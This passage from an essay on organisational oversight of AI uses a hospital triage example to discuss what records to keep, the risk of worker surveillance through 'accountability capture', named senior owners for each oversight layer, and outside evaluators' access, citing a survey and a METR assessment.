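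Colleagues are another safeguard that an employer can lose without noticing. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, and between them and its developers and the people it affects. AI can weaken the relationships among professionals by making a colleague's advice seem unnecessary. In an earlier staff study by Anthropic, one employee said that "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often". The junior share of the company's technical hires has since fallen from 27 to 9 per cent. If junior staff learn to judge code by writing it and asking about it, companies that hire few of them may later run short of people able to check an agent's work. An employer could give staff paid time to discuss doubtful cases, though they would then complete fewer reviews.

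### What to record

A useful record lets an investigator tell a careless overseer from one who had no real chance to catch the error. For the triage nurse, it would contain at least the following.

| Record | Question it answers | Whose conduct it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's details and the AI's ranking, as they appeared on the nurse's screen | Could the nurse have seen the error? | The designers of the system |
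| Time allowed, time taken and number of patients waiting | Was there time for a proper check? | The managers who set staffing, and the nurse |
| The targets in force, who approved them and when | What did the hospital reward? | Senior managers |
| Alerts to the nurse and to managers, and each person's response | Who knew of a problem, and what did they do? | The nurse and the managers |
| The options on the screen, and the outcome of earlier requests to stop the system | Could the nurse have acted? | The designers and managers |

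All the entries need to use the same clock so that reviewers can tell whether a warning about slowness reached the nurse before or after the wrong approval. The hospital should also save old versions of its targets and screens, because a later version may look much more reasonable than the one the nurse worked with.

### Accountability capture

Records like these can also become a new way to watch workers, as *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper builds on Philip Agre's 1990s idea of "capture", in which organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In accountability capture, an organisation rearranges its work to produce records that will satisfy an auditor, a regulator or its own managers, with side effects on the people recorded.

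Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Forty-seven per cent said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve staff performance. Almost a quarter said employees had resisted or tried to avoid the record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed figures to meet their performance targets and changed them back after an audit. In that workplace, tying the records to targets had made the records less useful for accountability.

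Tracking can also lead to more tracking. When companies began to count days in the office, some employees came in briefly and left. Amazon then required visits of at least two hours, which meant recording departures as well as arrivals. An employer might similarly start by timing overseers' decisions, then track their mouse movements because the times look suspicious, and then add a camera.

In the survey, 50 of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the changes positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But the respondents worked with the systems, and many may not have been observed themselves. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general, so the 47 per cent isn't an estimate for people who oversee AI.

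Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies against using such records for worker surveillance. They also point to three data protection principles: using records only for a stated purpose, collecting no more than that purpose needs, and deleting them when it ends. A purpose limit is easy to adopt, but it depends on the employer keeping its word, and only 18 per cent of respondents agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The limit would be more credible if managers couldn't open an overseer's records alone. A hospital could require a staff representative's consent, except after an injury or a complaint, and log every access.

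Collecting less data works well here because much of the record describes the hospital. Its targets, staffing levels and alert settings reveal almost nothing private about the nurse, so the hospital can keep them for years.

Deleting too much can also weaken oversight. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted images of people it didn't recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. If a hospital deleted every record that hadn't drawn a complaint, it would lose the evidence about patients who never learned that something had gone wrong. It could instead keep a small random sample of those records for longer, with codes in place of names.

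The surveillance objection is therefore a strong argument against recording everything an overseer does, but a much weaker one against recording managers' decisions. An employer that cites privacy to avoid recording the targets it sets is protecting itself.

### A senior owner for each layer

Records are of little use if nobody has to explain them. Each layer should have a named senior owner who can change it. In the hospital, one person would answer for the triage system's errors and could withdraw it. Another would answer for the nurses' training, staffing and written standard. A third would answer for the monitoring system's targets and the labels it uses to score people.

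Even if all three owners do their jobs well, the target could still leave nurses unable to catch heart attacks, so a fourth owner should answer for how the layers work together. That person would run the comparison with and without the target, count the errors that both checks miss, and have the power to suspend a target that makes nurses miss more. If different companies run the layers, this owner should work for the deployer, since the deployer chose to combine them.

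The argument for named owners is stronger than the evidence, because none of these studies compares organisations with and without them. Naming an owner could also create a more senior moral crumple zone, in which a manager takes the blame for a budget that the board refused to increase. The owner needs money and staff as well as a title, and a record of each request that someone above them turned down. Overseers are often the first to notice a fault that affects many cases, so they need a direct way to contact the owner and the developer.

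Outsiders may still have to take the organisation's word for all this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people oversee AI agents' actions. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

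A recent assessment shows both the value and the limits of such access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

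A hospital could give an outside reviewer of its oversight the same right. Details of the targets and alerts in place when a nurse made a mistake would rarely help a competitor, so the hospital would find it much harder to justify removing them.
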